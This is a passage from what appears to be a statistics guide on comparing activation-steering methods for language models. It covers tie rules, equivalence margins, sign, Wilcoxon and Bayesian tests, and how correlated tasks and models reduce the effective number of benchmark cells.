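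Part of that increase can come from the formula. Suppose 20% of judgments are ties. Researchers who drop them have to collect 731/0.8, or about 914 judgments. If they count each tie as half a win instead, the win rate falls from 56% to 54.8%, and the formula gives about 1,140. But the formula assumes that every judgment is a full win or a full loss, and counting ties as half-wins makes the scores vary less. With the correct variance, the required number is again about 914. Splitting ties wastes information only if the analysis then treats each tie as a win or loss decided by a coin toss. Splitting ties before a sign test has the same flaw.

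When a model judge scores on a short scale, responses that differ in quality can tie. On AxBench's three-point scale, two fluent, relevant responses that both express the concept fully will get the same score, even if a person reading them side by side would clearly prefer one. A tie on such a scale is therefore weak evidence that the responses are equally good. In side-by-side comparisons, researchers can have the judge label each tie as "both good" or "both bad", which separates ceiling ties from floor ties.

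### Local ROPE

A study needs a rule for how close two scores must be to count as a tie. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms on multiple data sets* (Wainer, 2022) gives the example of two classification methods with accuracies of 0.525 and 0.524 on the same dataset. Each accuracy is averaged over four folds, which are parts of the data that take turns as the test set.

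| Fold | Method A | Method B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.547 | 0.531 | +0.016 |
| 2 | 0.522 | 0.538 | −0.016 |
| 3 | 0.503 | 0.481 | +0.022 |
| 4 | 0.527 | 0.546 | −0.019 |

Each method wins two folds, and the gap between the averages is tiny compared with the variation from fold to fold. Wainer argues that this should count as a tie and proposes a rule called local ROPE, short for "region of practical equivalence". It is local because each cell gets its own threshold. Two methods tie if the gap between their averages is no larger than

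0.4 × √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2)

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two methods' scores across folds. Here these are 0.018 and 0.029, so the threshold is about 0.010, ten times the gap. If both methods used the same folds, the standard deviation of the paired differences replaces the square root. That gives a threshold of 0.0085, and the result is still a tie.

The figure of 0.4 comes from a calculation of the smallest gap a study can detect. Even if researchers accept a 30% risk of a false alarm and a 30% risk of a miss, they need about 30 folds per method to detect a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, or 15 with pairing. Most studies have 3 to 10 folds. Wainer suggests a figure of 0.2 for 100 measurements.

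In a steering study, runs would take the place of folds. The rule's threshold for a win is low when there are few runs. With five runs per method, it is only 0.63 standard errors of the difference, so two equally good methods would tie in just 47% of cells, and one of them would be scored as the winner in the rest.

The standard deviation has to come from whole runs or folds. Suppose a researcher applied the rule to individual prompts in the BIG5 test of Contrastive Covariance Steering, and scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across prompts. The threshold would be 8 points, so the method's 5.2-point lead on Gemma would count as a tie. But if the paired differences also had a standard deviation of 20 points, that lead, averaged over 459 prompts, would be more than five standard errors above zero.

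Another drawback is that the rule helps noisy methods. If a baseline's scores vary widely between runs, the threshold rises and some of the baseline's losses become ties.

Wainer also hoped that local ROPE would make his statistical model less overconfident about new datasets (see "What changes when more than two methods are compared?"), but it had little effect. Fewer than half of the win rates on new datasets fell inside the model's 90% intervals, with or without the rule. The check was rather harsh, though, because each win rate came from only ten new datasets, and the intervals didn't account for the noise this added.

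### Should only significant wins count?

A much stricter rule counts a win only if the difference within the cell is statistically significant and treats everything else as a tie. Demšar's example of 1,000 small wins out of 1,000 is an objection to this rule (see "How many wins are enough?"). Supporters of the rule say that random wins shouldn't count. Demšar replies that a significance test can't separate random differences from real ones, since it only measures how improbable a result would be if the methods were equal. The rule therefore sets an arbitrary threshold at p = 0.05 and makes the overall comparison less reliable.

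The two rules have very different effects, although local ROPE might seem open to the same objection. Suppose a method is truly better by one standard error of the difference in each of the 12 cells. With five runs per method, normal noise of known size, and ties dropped from the sign test, the rules compare as follows.

| What counts as a win | Average wins | Average losses | Average ties | Chance that the sign test gives p < 0.05 |
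|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any lead | 10.1 | 1.9 | 0 | 71% |
| A lead larger than local ROPE | 7.7 | 0.6 | 3.7 | 68% |
| A significant lead | 2.0 | 0.02 | 10.0 | 1% |

Counting only significant wins discards nearly all the evidence. Local ROPE discards almost none, because the cells it turns into ties include most of the accidental losses as well as some of the wins. Demšar's objection is therefore decisive against counting only significant wins but weak against local ROPE. Local ROPE doesn't improve the test either, so the main reason to use it is that readers may find it misleading to see 0.525 against 0.524 listed as a win.

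Significance within a cell still matters for claims about that cell. A researcher who says that a method helps on sentiment but not on personality needs evidence for both claims, and a one-point lead in a noisy cell isn't enough.

Demšar's example also assumes that the 1,000 experiments are independent, which they wouldn't be if the same judge favoured one method's style in all of them. Even if the wins are real, they may all be too small to matter.

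### Choosing an equivalence margin

An equivalence margin is the largest score difference that is too small to matter in practice. Unlike the threshold in local ROPE, it doesn't depend on how noisy the scores are. More runs can make a lead of 0.01 certain even if the lead is too small to matter.

The margin should depend on the decision the comparison is meant to inform. If activation steering would require a company to host its own model, for example, the margin could be the smallest improvement over prompting that would justify the cost. To judge that, it helps to think in terms of responses. On AxBench's scale, a gain of 0.05 is equivalent to one response in 20 rising from 0 to 1. The margin should also be no smaller than the variation that arises by chance. On AxBench, 0.01 would be too small, because prompting's two scores on Gemma-2-2B differ by 0.033 by chance alone.

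A single tie margin may not suit every cell. Wainer discusses a proposal by Benavoli and colleagues to treat accuracy differences of less than one percentage point as unimportant, and points out that one point means little at 79% but a lot at 98%. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of errors. For scores near 100%, a margin defined as a share of the remaining errors may work better.

Researchers should write down the margin before they see any results. Otherwise, they can choose a margin of 0.05 to count a lead of 0.08 as a win, or a margin of 0.10 to count a deficit of 0.08 as a tie.

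### "Not significant" does not mean "equal"

A study with 500 judgments would quite often miss the difference between two models when one wins 56% of the time, as in Lee's example. Lee says such a miss should be attributed to the limited number of judgments, not taken as evidence that the models are equal. Among 34 pairs of models with at least 200 votes each on Chatbot Arena, six had win rates within ten points of 50%. At the median for those six, a study would need about 506 votes to detect the difference.

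To show that two methods are equivalent, researchers need a test designed for that purpose. Wainer notes that such tests exist but are rare in computing. A common version has three steps:

1. Choose the margin m in advance.
2. Calculate a 90% confidence interval for the average paired difference.
3. Declare the methods equivalent if the whole interval lies between −m and +m.

The interval is 90% because the procedure amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the margin. The table shows four invented results with a margin of 0.10.

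| Average difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| +0.03 | −0.02 to +0.08 | Equivalent |
| +0.03 | −0.15 to +0.21 | Undecided |
| +0.05 | +0.02 to +0.08 | Better, but by too little to matter |
| +0.25 | +0.14 to +0.36 | Better by more than the margin |

The top two results have the same average, and neither is significant, but only one of them supports a claim of equality.

A small study can pass this test if its differences are consistent. With 12 independent cells and paired differences that have a standard deviation of 0.10, the interval extends about 0.05 on either side of the average. Two methods that are truly equal would then pass roughly 90% of the time.

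Win counts need far more cells to show that two methods are equivalent. Wainer treats two methods as equivalent if the probability that one beats the other on a dataset is between 45% and 55%, which he calls a somewhat arbitrary range. In one of his comparisons, two methods had 9 wins, 8 losses and 3 ties on 20 datasets, but his model gave only a 49% probability that they were equivalent by this definition. With equal wins and losses and no ties, it would take about 270 cells for an ordinary 90% confidence interval to fit inside that range.

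## When do averages and win counts disagree?

A method can win most cells and still have the lower average, even if every score is exact. The table shows invented scores out of 100 for two methods on five tasks.

| Task | Method A | Method B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62 | 60 | +2 |
| 2 | 71 | 70 | +1 |
| 3 | 55 | 52 | +3 |
| 4 | 80 | 78 | +2 |
| 5 | 40 | 58 | −18 |
| Average | 61.6 | 63.6 | −2.0 |

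Method A wins four of the five cells and Method B wins one, but Method B's average is 2 points higher.

### Which result matters to which user

B is the better choice for someone who will use the method equally often on all five tasks. Anyone else should weight the tasks by how often they expect to do each one. A leads by an average of 2 points on the first four tasks and trails by 18 on the fifth, so A is the better choice if task 5 makes up less than 10% of the work.

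Someone who needs a method that rarely fails should look at the lowest scores. If scores below 50 are unusable, A fails on one task and B on none.

Someone with a single task needs only that task's row. For task 3, the choice is A. The other rows matter only if the task 3 score is noisy and the tasks are similar enough that results on one help predict results on another.

None of these users needs the win count itself. A win count is most useful when the sizes of the differences can't be compared across cells, which is also the main objection to averaging.

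### Three objections to averaging

The first objection is that the scores may have different scales. Wainer gives the example of a method whose typical error is $30,000 when predicting house prices and 3.3 when predicting wine quality. The average of those two errors is meaningless. Even percentages can be hard to compare, because a one-point difference in accuracy matters more near 100% than lower down.

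One cell can also dominate the average, as task 5 does above. Demšar thinks averaging is usually inappropriate for this reason, because researchers generally prefer methods that do well on as many problems as possible. He makes an exception for closely related problems, such as medical databases on one disease from several hospitals. But a steering method that fails badly on one kind of task has a serious fault, and an average at least reflects it.

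Finally, a plain average weights every cell equally, usually without anyone having decided that the cells are equally important. SteerScope's composite of eleven side effects has the same problem.

All three objections apply to a table in the study of Contrastive Covariance Steering. Xenos and colleagues don't average over their four benchmarks, but a reader might. These are their scores for two of the baselines on Gemma-2-9B.

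| Benchmark | Scale | Unsteered | Difference of means | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0–100 | 79.5 | 84.8 | 71.9 |
| AxBench | 0–2 | 0.17 | 0.48 | 1.03 |
| BIG5 | 0–100 | 60.7 | 77.2 | 70.4 |
| Emotions | 0–100 | 23.2 | 78.9 | 76.7 |

Difference-of-means steering wins three of the four cells. It also has the higher average, 60.3 against 55.0, but only because AxBench is scored from 0 to 2, so prompting's large win there barely affects the average. Multiplying the AxBench scores by 50 puts all four benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 100, and prompting then leads by 67.6 to 66.2.

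Prompting's lead in the plain average depends on the weights. If the other three benchmarks are weighted equally, prompting leads whenever AxBench has more than 21% of the total weight, and a plain average gives it 25%. Weighting by concept would give AxBench far more, since its score covers 50 concepts, while the BIG5 score covers five traits and the emotion score covers seven emotions. With weights by concept, and TruthfulQA counted as one concept, prompting leads by 56.1 to 35.3.

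### How rescaling changes the order

There are several standard ways to make scores comparable. The table applies some of them to the same two methods.

| Summary over the four benchmarks | Difference of means | Prompting | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the scores as printed | 60.3 | 55.0 | Difference of means |
| Average on a common 0–100 scale | 66.2 | 67.6 | Prompting |
| Average gain over the unsteered model, common scale | 23.3 | 24.7 | Prompting |
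| Average gain as a share of the unsteered score | 114% | 186% | Prompting |
| Average gain as a share of the largest possible gain | 39% | 26% | Difference of means |
| Average standardised score | 0.38 | 0.07 | Difference of means |

Subtracting the unsteered score shows how much steering contributed, but it can't change which method leads, because both methods lose the same amount in each cell.

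Dividing gains by the unsteered score can change how methods rank, and a very low unsteered score can dominate the result. Prompting's gain on AxBench is 0.86 on a base of 0.17, or 506%, which is more than its other three percentages combined. Changing the unsteered score by 0.01 in either direction would move that figure by more than 30 percentage points. Dividing by the largest possible gain instead magnifies differences where the unsteered model already does well. On TruthfulQA, the model had only 20.5 points left to gain, so prompting's loss of 7.6 points counts as −37%.

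To standardise the scores, one subtracts the average of all the methods in a cell and divides by their standard deviation.

This table uses eight methods: prompting, the six activation baselines and fully tuned Contrastive Covariance Steering. The drawback is that adding or removing a method can change the gap between two others.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how steering one behaviour changes others, across 67 behaviours. Each behaviour tolerates a different range of steering strengths, so the researchers multiply the change per unit of strength by the width of that range. The ranges also vary between models, so they compare effects only within a model. Separately, they divide each effect by its standard error to check that it isn't noise. This ratio measures certainty and shouldn't go into an average of effect sizes, because four times as many prompts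 would roughly double it without making the effect any larger.

Dividing by a method's own gain can also mislead. Yang and colleagues measure how well steering carries over to other languages by dividing the average gain in four of them by the gain in English. They sensibly exclude methods with an English gain below 0.1, because a method that gained 0.02 in English and 0.03 elsewhere would score 150%. The ratio can mislead even above that threshold. On Gemma-2-2B, DiffMean kept 46% of its English gain and FLAS, which uses a second network to generate the steering, kept 43%. Yet FLAS raised the concept mark more than DiffMean in the other languages and did less damage to relevance and fluency.

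Medians and trimmed means limit the influence of the dominant cell. In the five-task example, the median difference is +2, and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest differences, is +1.7. Both favour A, but they do so by ignoring task 5, which may be the most important result in the table. The median difference also always favours a method that wins more than half the cells, so in those cases it adds a size to the win count but can't change the direction.

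### The Wilcoxon signed-ranks test

The Wilcoxon test is a compromise between counting wins and averaging. It ranks the differences by size and uses the ranks instead of the sizes. Demšar's example compares the decision-tree program with its tuned version on 14 datasets, scored on a scale where 1 is perfect. The differences below are in thousandths, with plus signs where the tuned version did better.

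| Difference | 0 | 0 | +5 | −5 | +6 | +7 | −8 | +9 | +17 | +21 | +22 | +33 | +47 | +63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |

1. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs. Equal sizes share the average of their ranks.
2. Add up the ranks of the tuned version's wins, which gives 91.5, and of its losses, which gives 10.5.
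3. Split the ranks of the two zeros evenly, which makes the sums 93 and 12.
4. Compare the smaller sum with the critical value for 14 datasets, which is 21 at the 5% level. Since 12 is below 21, the difference is significant.

The p-value is about 0.009, compared with 0.057 for the sign test with ties split. Both losses are small, but the sign test ignores their size. The zeros matter much less here than in the sign test because they have the lowest ranks. Dropping them gives rank sums of 71.5 and 6.5 and a p-value of about 0.007.

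Using only the ranks protects the test from extreme values, but it can also hide a very large loss. If the tuned version had lost by 0.300 on one dataset instead of 0.008, the loss would get rank 14 and the smaller rank sum would rise to 19. The tuned version would still be significantly better on the test, although its average would be 0.005 lower than the original's.

The test also depends on the scales, because it ranks the differences by size. On the four Gemma benchmarks, prompting's win on AxBench is the smallest difference on the printed scales and the largest on the common scale. Moving to the common scale therefore raises prompting's rank sum from 1 to 4 and lowers the other method's from 9 to 6.

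The Wilcoxon test also assumes the differences are symmetric about their centre. *A Bayesian Wilcoxon signed-rank test based on the Dirichlet process* (Benavoli, Mangili and colleagues, 2014) gives a case where they aren't. One method wins on about 62% of datasets by up to 5 points, but its losses can reach 12 points, so on average it is about half a point worse. With enough datasets, a good test of the median would almost always detect that the method's median difference is above zero. The Wilcoxon test detects this only about 6.5% of the time, however many datasets there are.

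Differences between steering methods can easily be asymmetric. DiffMean beat prompting by at most 0.26 points on general aims and lost by up to 3.07 on exact markers. In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) advise choosing between the sign test and the Wilcoxon test according to whether symmetry is plausible. Symmetry is often implausible for a table that mixes general aims and exact markers.

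### The Bayesian signed-rank test

With enough datasets, the Wilcoxon test will also detect differences too small to matter. In simulations with 50 datasets, *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) found that the test rejected equality between two practically equivalent methods about 25% of the time.

Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, recommend Bayesian tests with an equivalence margin. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which expresses what the researcher assumes before seeing the data, and updates it with the results. Their version of the signed-rank test works like this:

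1. Choose the margin.
2. Add an imaginary cell to the table, with a difference of zero and, on average, half the weight of a real cell. This is the prior.
3. Give all the cells random weights that add up to 1.
4. Average the differences for every pair of cells, including each cell with itself. If the average is above the margin, add the pair's weight to "A better". If it is below minus the margin, add it to "B better". Otherwise, add it to "practically equal".
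5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, and record how often each of the three outcomes has the most weight.

The test reports those three shares as probabilities. The table shows some of their results for classification methods on 54 datasets, with a margin of one percentage point of accuracy.

| First method | Second method | Wilcoxon p | First better | Practically equal | Second better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
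| Naive Bayes | AODE | 0.000001 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.897 |
| J48 | J48 grafted | under 0.001 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| AODE | Hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.001 | 0.956 | 0.042 |
| Naive Bayes | J48 | 0.463 | 0.228 | 0.004 | 0.768 |

The difference between the two J48 methods is statistically significant but too small to matter. The last two rows both have large p-values, but only AODE and hidden naive Bayes are practically equal. Naive Bayes and J48 probably differ, but we can't tell from the data which is better.

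The 0.897 is the probability that "AODE better" is the most common of the three outcomes, not the chance that AODE will win on the next dataset. These probabilities also depend on the model. For AODE against J48, the signed-rank test gives a 0.911 probability that AODE is better. A hierarchical model, which also uses the noise within each dataset, gives 0.46, with a 0.51 probability that the two classifiers are practically equal.

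### The prior when there are few cells

With 54 datasets, the prior hardly matters. When Benavoli, Corani and colleagues moved the prior's imaginary cell from zero to a huge win for either method, AODE's probability of beating naive Bayes stayed between 0.888 and 0.904.

The prior matters more with five cells. If A wins all five by more than twice the margin, the test gives a probability of 0.999 that A is better when the prior's imaginary cell is at zero, and 0.93 when that cell is an enormous win for B. With 12 wins out of 12, the probability is 0.996 even when the imaginary cell is an enormous win for B.

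Five wins out of five give a p-value of 0.0625 in the sign test, so 0.999 certainly looks too confident, and even 0.93 may be. The test only puts random weights on the cells already in the table, so apart from the imaginary cell, it doesn't allow for a new task unlike the first five. Resampling five seeds likewise doesn't allow for a new seed unlike those five.

The 2014 paper proposes running the test with the imaginary cell at both extremes and withholding a verdict if the decision changes. It checked this by repeatedly drawing 15 datasets from a pool of 70 and measuring how often two such draws led to the same decision. For the Wilcoxon test, they did so about 90% of the time when both extremes agreed and about 50% of the time when they didn't, which is no better than chance. A steering study with five or six cells should report the results at both extremes. It should also state its margin,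 since baycomp, a software library for these tests, leaves the margin to the user and omits "practically equal" from the output if none is set.

### What to print and what to choose in advance

The best way to report a small comparison is to show the full table of paired differences. A table with a dozen cells takes little space, and readers can apply their own weights or pick out the task they care about. Below the table, the paper should give the mean and median difference, an interval for the mean, and the numbers of wins, ties and losses.

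For the five-task example, the mean is −2.0, with a 95% interval from −13.1 to +9.1, the median is +2, and A has 4 wins, no ties and 1 loss. The gap between the mean and the median suggests an unusual cell, and the wide interval shows that five cells are too few to tell which method is better on average. The win count shows that A leads consistently elsewhere, but a win count alone doesn't distinguish a narrow win, such as the 0.2-point one for Contrastive Covariance Steering, from a wide one.

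No single number can replace the full table of results. In an example from the 2015 paper, one method scores 50 on ten datasets and 80 on ten others, while a second method scores 80 on the first ten and 50 on the rest. The means are equal, each method has ten wins, and the t-test, the Wilcoxon test and the sign test all give p = 1. Yet the methods differ by 30 points on every dataset, so anyone who knew which kind of dataset they had would know which method to use.

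Researchers who report many summaries and choose the main one after seeing the results can usually find one that favors their method. Of the six summaries of the Gemma benchmarks, three favor one method and three favor the other, and there is a reasonable argument for using each summary. Researchers should therefore choose one primary summary before they see any results, along with the scale, the weights and the rule for ties, and report the others as secondary.

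For most steering studies, the mean paired difference on a common scale is the best primary summary. It reflects the size of a collapse, and readers can see and dispute its weights. If the benchmarks have no defensible common scale, the win count is better, reported alongside the worst cell. A study of a safety behaviour that must not fail could reasonably use the worst cell as its primary summary. That cell needs more runs than the rest, because the lowest of several noisy scores tends to be too low by chance.

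## Are twelve cells really twelve pieces of evidence?

On AxBench, prompting beat Contrastive Covariance Steering (CCS) by 0.19 points on each of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. The sign test assumes that cells are independent, so it counts these as three separate losses, but they look more like one result measured three times.

Cells for the same task share prompts, training examples and a definition of success. Cells for the same model share its quirks, and models from the same family also share much of their training data. A single judge often grades nearly everything. Xenos and colleagues used Qwen-2.5-32B as the judge on three of their four benchmarks, so if it scored CCS's style slightly too high, that bias would have affected nine of the twelve cells.

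Pairing doesn't solve this problem. It removes the effect of a task's difficulty, but one method may still be better on that task for a reason that applies to every model. How much independent evidence the cells provide therefore depends on the correlation between the paired differences, not between the scores.

### How far steering results follow the task

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this on two models that are now dated, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They used 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about a persona or behaviour, and did the following for each:

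1. Build a difference-of-means vector from 40% of the questions, and keep half of the questions for testing.
2. Steer the model at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5.
3. At each strength, measure how strongly the model favours the answer that shows the behaviour.
4. Fit a straight line to the seven results. Its slope is the dataset's "steerability".

Datasets that were easy to steer on one model were mostly easy on the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77 across 40 datasets (95% interval roughly 0.6 to 0.87). The correlation was 0.59 when the researchers added instructions to the test prompts that they hadn't used when building the vector.

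The rank correlation shows that behaviours that are easy to steer in one model tend to be easy to steer in the other. This is a narrower claim than Tan and colleagues' conclusion that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, not the model. The correlation doesn't show that steering works equally well on both models, since it would be exactly the same if steering worked half as well on Qwen for every dataset. Results from two models also provide little evidence about a third.

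Changing how the vector is built doesn't alter the pattern much. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 such datasets from seven types of training prompt, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples and the answer itself. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). Yet their effects correlated across datasets, with many correlations above 0.8, and no prompt type was consistently best. Steering backfired on 3% to 50% of questions, depending on the dataset. Braun tested only Llama-2-7B-Chat, so these results don't show how models differ.

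Compared with the unsteered model, a vector method will therefore tend to do well or badly on whole tasks at a time. Subtracting one vector method's score from that of a similar one should remove much of this shared effect, and the remaining differences may be closer to independent.

Prompting and activation steering are less alike, and which one wins can depend on the task. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared them on 50 behaviours in five categories, steering Llama-3.1-8B with difference-of-means vectors. A judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

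| Category | Steering | Prompting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 | +2.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 | +1.9 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 | −21.6 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 | −37.7 |

Results in the fifth category, style and format, varied widely. A researcher who drew twelve behaviours from the top two rows would probably find steering slightly ahead, while one who drew them from the bottom two would find it far behind. Bas and Novak suggest that steering can shift a model's dispositions but can't supply knowledge about, say, Marie Curie. They steered only one model, at one layer, so the pattern may not hold for other models or layers. One caption also names the prompted model as Llama-2-70B. If that is correct, the two methods were run on different models.

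### The effective number of cells

Medical researchers face the same problem when they sample many patients from a few clinics. They describe it with the intra-cluster correlation ρ, which *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines as

ρ = b / (b + w)

where b is the variance between groups and w is the variance within them. In a steering table grouped by task, b is how much the paired difference varies between tasks, and w is how much it varies between models on the same task.

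Suppose each task has m cells and each paired difference has variance σ². The sum of one task's differences has a variance of mσ² from the cells themselves, plus m(m − 1)ρσ² because they move together. That is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times the variance of independent cells, a ratio that *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* calls the design effect. Dividing the n cells in the table by it gives the effective number of cells:

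n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 12 cells from three models on each of four tasks, with ρ = 0.8, the effective sample size is 12 / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 4.6. It would be 12 if ρ were 0 and 4, the number of tasks, if ρ were 1.

| Design, with ρ = 0.8 within tasks | Cells | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 4 tasks × 3 models | 12 | 4.6 |
| 4 tasks × 6 models | 24 | 4.8 |
| 8 tasks × 3 models | 24 | 9.2 |

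Doubling the models adds almost nothing here. Even with unlimited models, four tasks would never be worth more than 4/0.8 = 5 independent cells.

The correlation also makes lopsided records much more common. If the 12 cells are independent, two equally good methods produce a record of at least 10–2 in 3.9% of studies. If the differences are normally distributed with ρ = 0.8, the share rises to about 16%.

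A small table gives a very poor estimate of ρ. The next table shows CCS's lead over difference-of-means steering on the three benchmarks that share a judge, with AxBench rescaled to 0–100.

| Benchmark | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AxBench | 23.5 | 22.5 | 18.0 | 21.3 |
| Emotions | 19.1 | 18.2 | 10.5 | 15.9 |
| BIG5 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 5.2 | 7.4 |

The usual estimate of ρ from these nine leads is 0.80, but its 95% interval runs from 0.20 to 0.99. A 12-cell study with the same layout could therefore be equivalent to between 4.0 and 8.6 independent cells. A typical value from another field wouldn't help much, because most values in cluster-randomised studies are between 0 and 0.20, which may be far too low for steering.

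The formula also accounts for only one kind of grouping. Gemma has the smallest lead on all three benchmarks, so cells that share a model seem to be correlated too.

### Recounting the twelve wins

Fully tuned CCS beat every activation baseline in all 12 cells. The strength of that record depends on what counts as one observation.

| Unit | Wins–losses | Sign test p |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | 12–0 | 0.0005 |
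| Task | 4–0 | 0.125 |
| Model | 3–0 | 0.25 |

The first p-value assumes that the cells are independent. The second treats the three models as repeats of one measurement, so it is too large unless ρ is 1. If ρ is 0.8 within tasks and the tasks are independent, one of two equally good methods would win all twelve cells about 3% of the time.

With its two extra settings fixed, CCS beat Linear-AcT in 10 of the 12 cells (p = 0.039). Both losses were on BIG5, where the differences between CCS and Linear-AcT were −2.8, +2.6 and −0.2, averaging about −0.1. Counting by task instead of by cell gives CCS a 3–1 record (p = 0.625).

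Defenders of CCS can fairly reply that four units are too few for a sign test to detect a difference, however wide the margins. On AxBench, the tuned method scored 75% to 151% higher than difference-of-means steering. A t-test, which takes the size of the leads into account, gives p = 0.067 for the three task averages in the table above and 0.015 for the three model averages. Both p-values are based on only three values and assume a normal distribution, but they show that the margins contain information that a 3–0 count leaves out.

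An experiment also suggests why CCS works. Xenos and colleagues skewed the training examples for ten AxBench concepts so that about 90% came from one group of topics. This lowered the score of a vector without CCS's filtering step by 46%, from 0.565 to 0.306, but lowered CCS's score by only 12%. If CCS works by removing stray topics, it should also help on other tasks whose examples have the same flaw. CCS is very probably better than these baselines on tasks like the ones tested, but the figure of 0.0005 greatly overstates the evidence about new kinds of task.

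### Four ways to allow for shared tasks and models

The simplest remedy, which needs no estimate of ρ, is to average the paired differences within each task and analyse only those averages. The nine leads average 14.9 points. Treating them as independent gives a 95% interval from 9.7 to 20.1. Using the three task averages gives an interval from −2.6 to 32.4, mainly because a t-interval based on three values extends 4.3 standard errors on either side of the mean. With four tasks, that would fall to 3.2. The task averages still share the same three models, so a claim about new models needs a second analysis that averages within each model.

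Another option is a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks instead of single cells, which the software library *evalci* (2026) can do. To account for shared models too, researchers can draw tasks and models separately and use the cells where they meet. The method works well with many groups but badly with three or four. As with three seeds, the interval for the nine leads runs from the lowest task average to the highest, 7.4 to 21.3, and any 4–0 record will look significant.

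Leaving out one task or model at a time works even in a tiny table, though it checks how stable a result is and is not a statistical test. CCS's average lead over difference-of-means steering stays between 11.7 and 18.6 points whichever benchmark is left out, and between 13.9 and 16.7 points whichever model is left out. Its 9–3 record against prompting is much less stable. It becomes 9–0 (p = 0.004) without AxBench, but 6–3 (p = 0.51) if any one of the other benchmarks is left out instead. The check can't show how the result would change on kinds of task that were never in the table.

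The most complete remedy is to fit a statistical model with task and model effects:

difference = overall lead + task effect + model effect + remainder

The software estimates how much each part varies and uses those estimates to calculate the uncertainty of the overall lead. For the nine leads, tasks account for about 81% of the variance, models for 15% and the remainder for 4%. The standard error of the average is 4.4 points, but it would be 2.3 if the cells were independent. This approach also works when cells are missing from the table.

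However, it needs enough groups to estimate those variances. If the true ρ within tasks were 0.5, a table of four tasks and three models would give an estimate of zero or less about 14% of the time. Software that rounds negative estimates up to zero would then treat the cells as independent. The simplest versions also assume the correlation is the same in every group. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026), which fits such a model to groups of related questions, warns that this is only an approximation when some groups are more repetitive than others.

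Bowyer and colleagues tested several ways of calculating intervals for small sets of grouped questions and favour a Bayesian model that includes the grouping. With only four tasks, its intervals will depend heavily on the prior for how much tasks vary. A larger study of similar methods would be a reasonable basis for that prior.

### Methods that failed on other models

None of these remedies can make up for not testing more models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on many more models than the handful used in earlier studies of them.

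The first was DoLa, which aims to make answers more factual by favouring words whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. The DoLa paper reported results only for the Llama 1 family. Da Silva and colleagues tested it on ten models from seven families, using the best settings they found for each. On TruthfulQA, accuracy rose from 26% to 32% on Llama 1 and from 23% to 26% on Pythia. It didn't change on five models and fell by 2 to 5 points on the other three. Part of the original gain came from a scoring error. On another TruthfulQA measure, Llama 1's published score rose from 0.41 to 0.64, but correct scoring gave 0.52.

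The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress worked examples into a vector, so the model can do a task without seeing the examples. The researchers tested them on 11 tasks, such as giving antonyms or translating words, using up to 36 models from 14 families. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given share of the accuracy the model had with five examples in its prompt.

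| Share of five-example accuracy | Function vectors, default settings | Function vectors, tuned | Task vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

These figures are probably generous, because they use the best result over all layers and settings. Even so, tuned function vectors reached less than half the five-example accuracy in about a quarter of the combinations.

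The failures were also hard to predict. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' design features, including vocabulary size and the number of layers and attention heads, but found no clear pattern. Further training to follow instructions tended to make function vectors work better and task vectors work worse.

These results are compatible with those of Tan and colleagues, because two models can agree on which tasks are easiest to steer even if a method works much better on one of them. The methods also differ between the studies, so the share of variance due to models in one may not apply to the other.

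### Choosing tasks and models

A new cell adds the most evidence when both its task and its model are new. The next table compares four ways of allocating 12 cells, using the variances estimated from CCS's nine leads.

| Design | Standard error of the average lead |
|---|---|
| 2 tasks × 6 models | 5.1 |
| 4 tasks × 3 models | 3.9 |
| 12 tasks, each on one of 3 models | 2.7 |
| 12 tasks, each on a different model | 2.2 |

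The estimates are rough, and for a method like DoLa the variation between models would probably matter more. Spreading the cells out takes more setup, and with one cell per task, nobody can tell whether a bad result is due to the task, the model or noise. A reasonable compromise is to run many tasks on one model each and repeat a few of them on every model.

Tasks for comparing steering methods should include both broad aims and exact markers, and both dispositions and behaviours that require knowledge. Four personality tests add much less evidence than four tasks that vary in these ways. The models should come from different families and include at least one that the researchers didn't use while developing the method. If the budget allows only one kind of task or one model family, the paper should limit its claim to that kind or family, however many cells the method wins.

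## What changes when more than two methods are compared?

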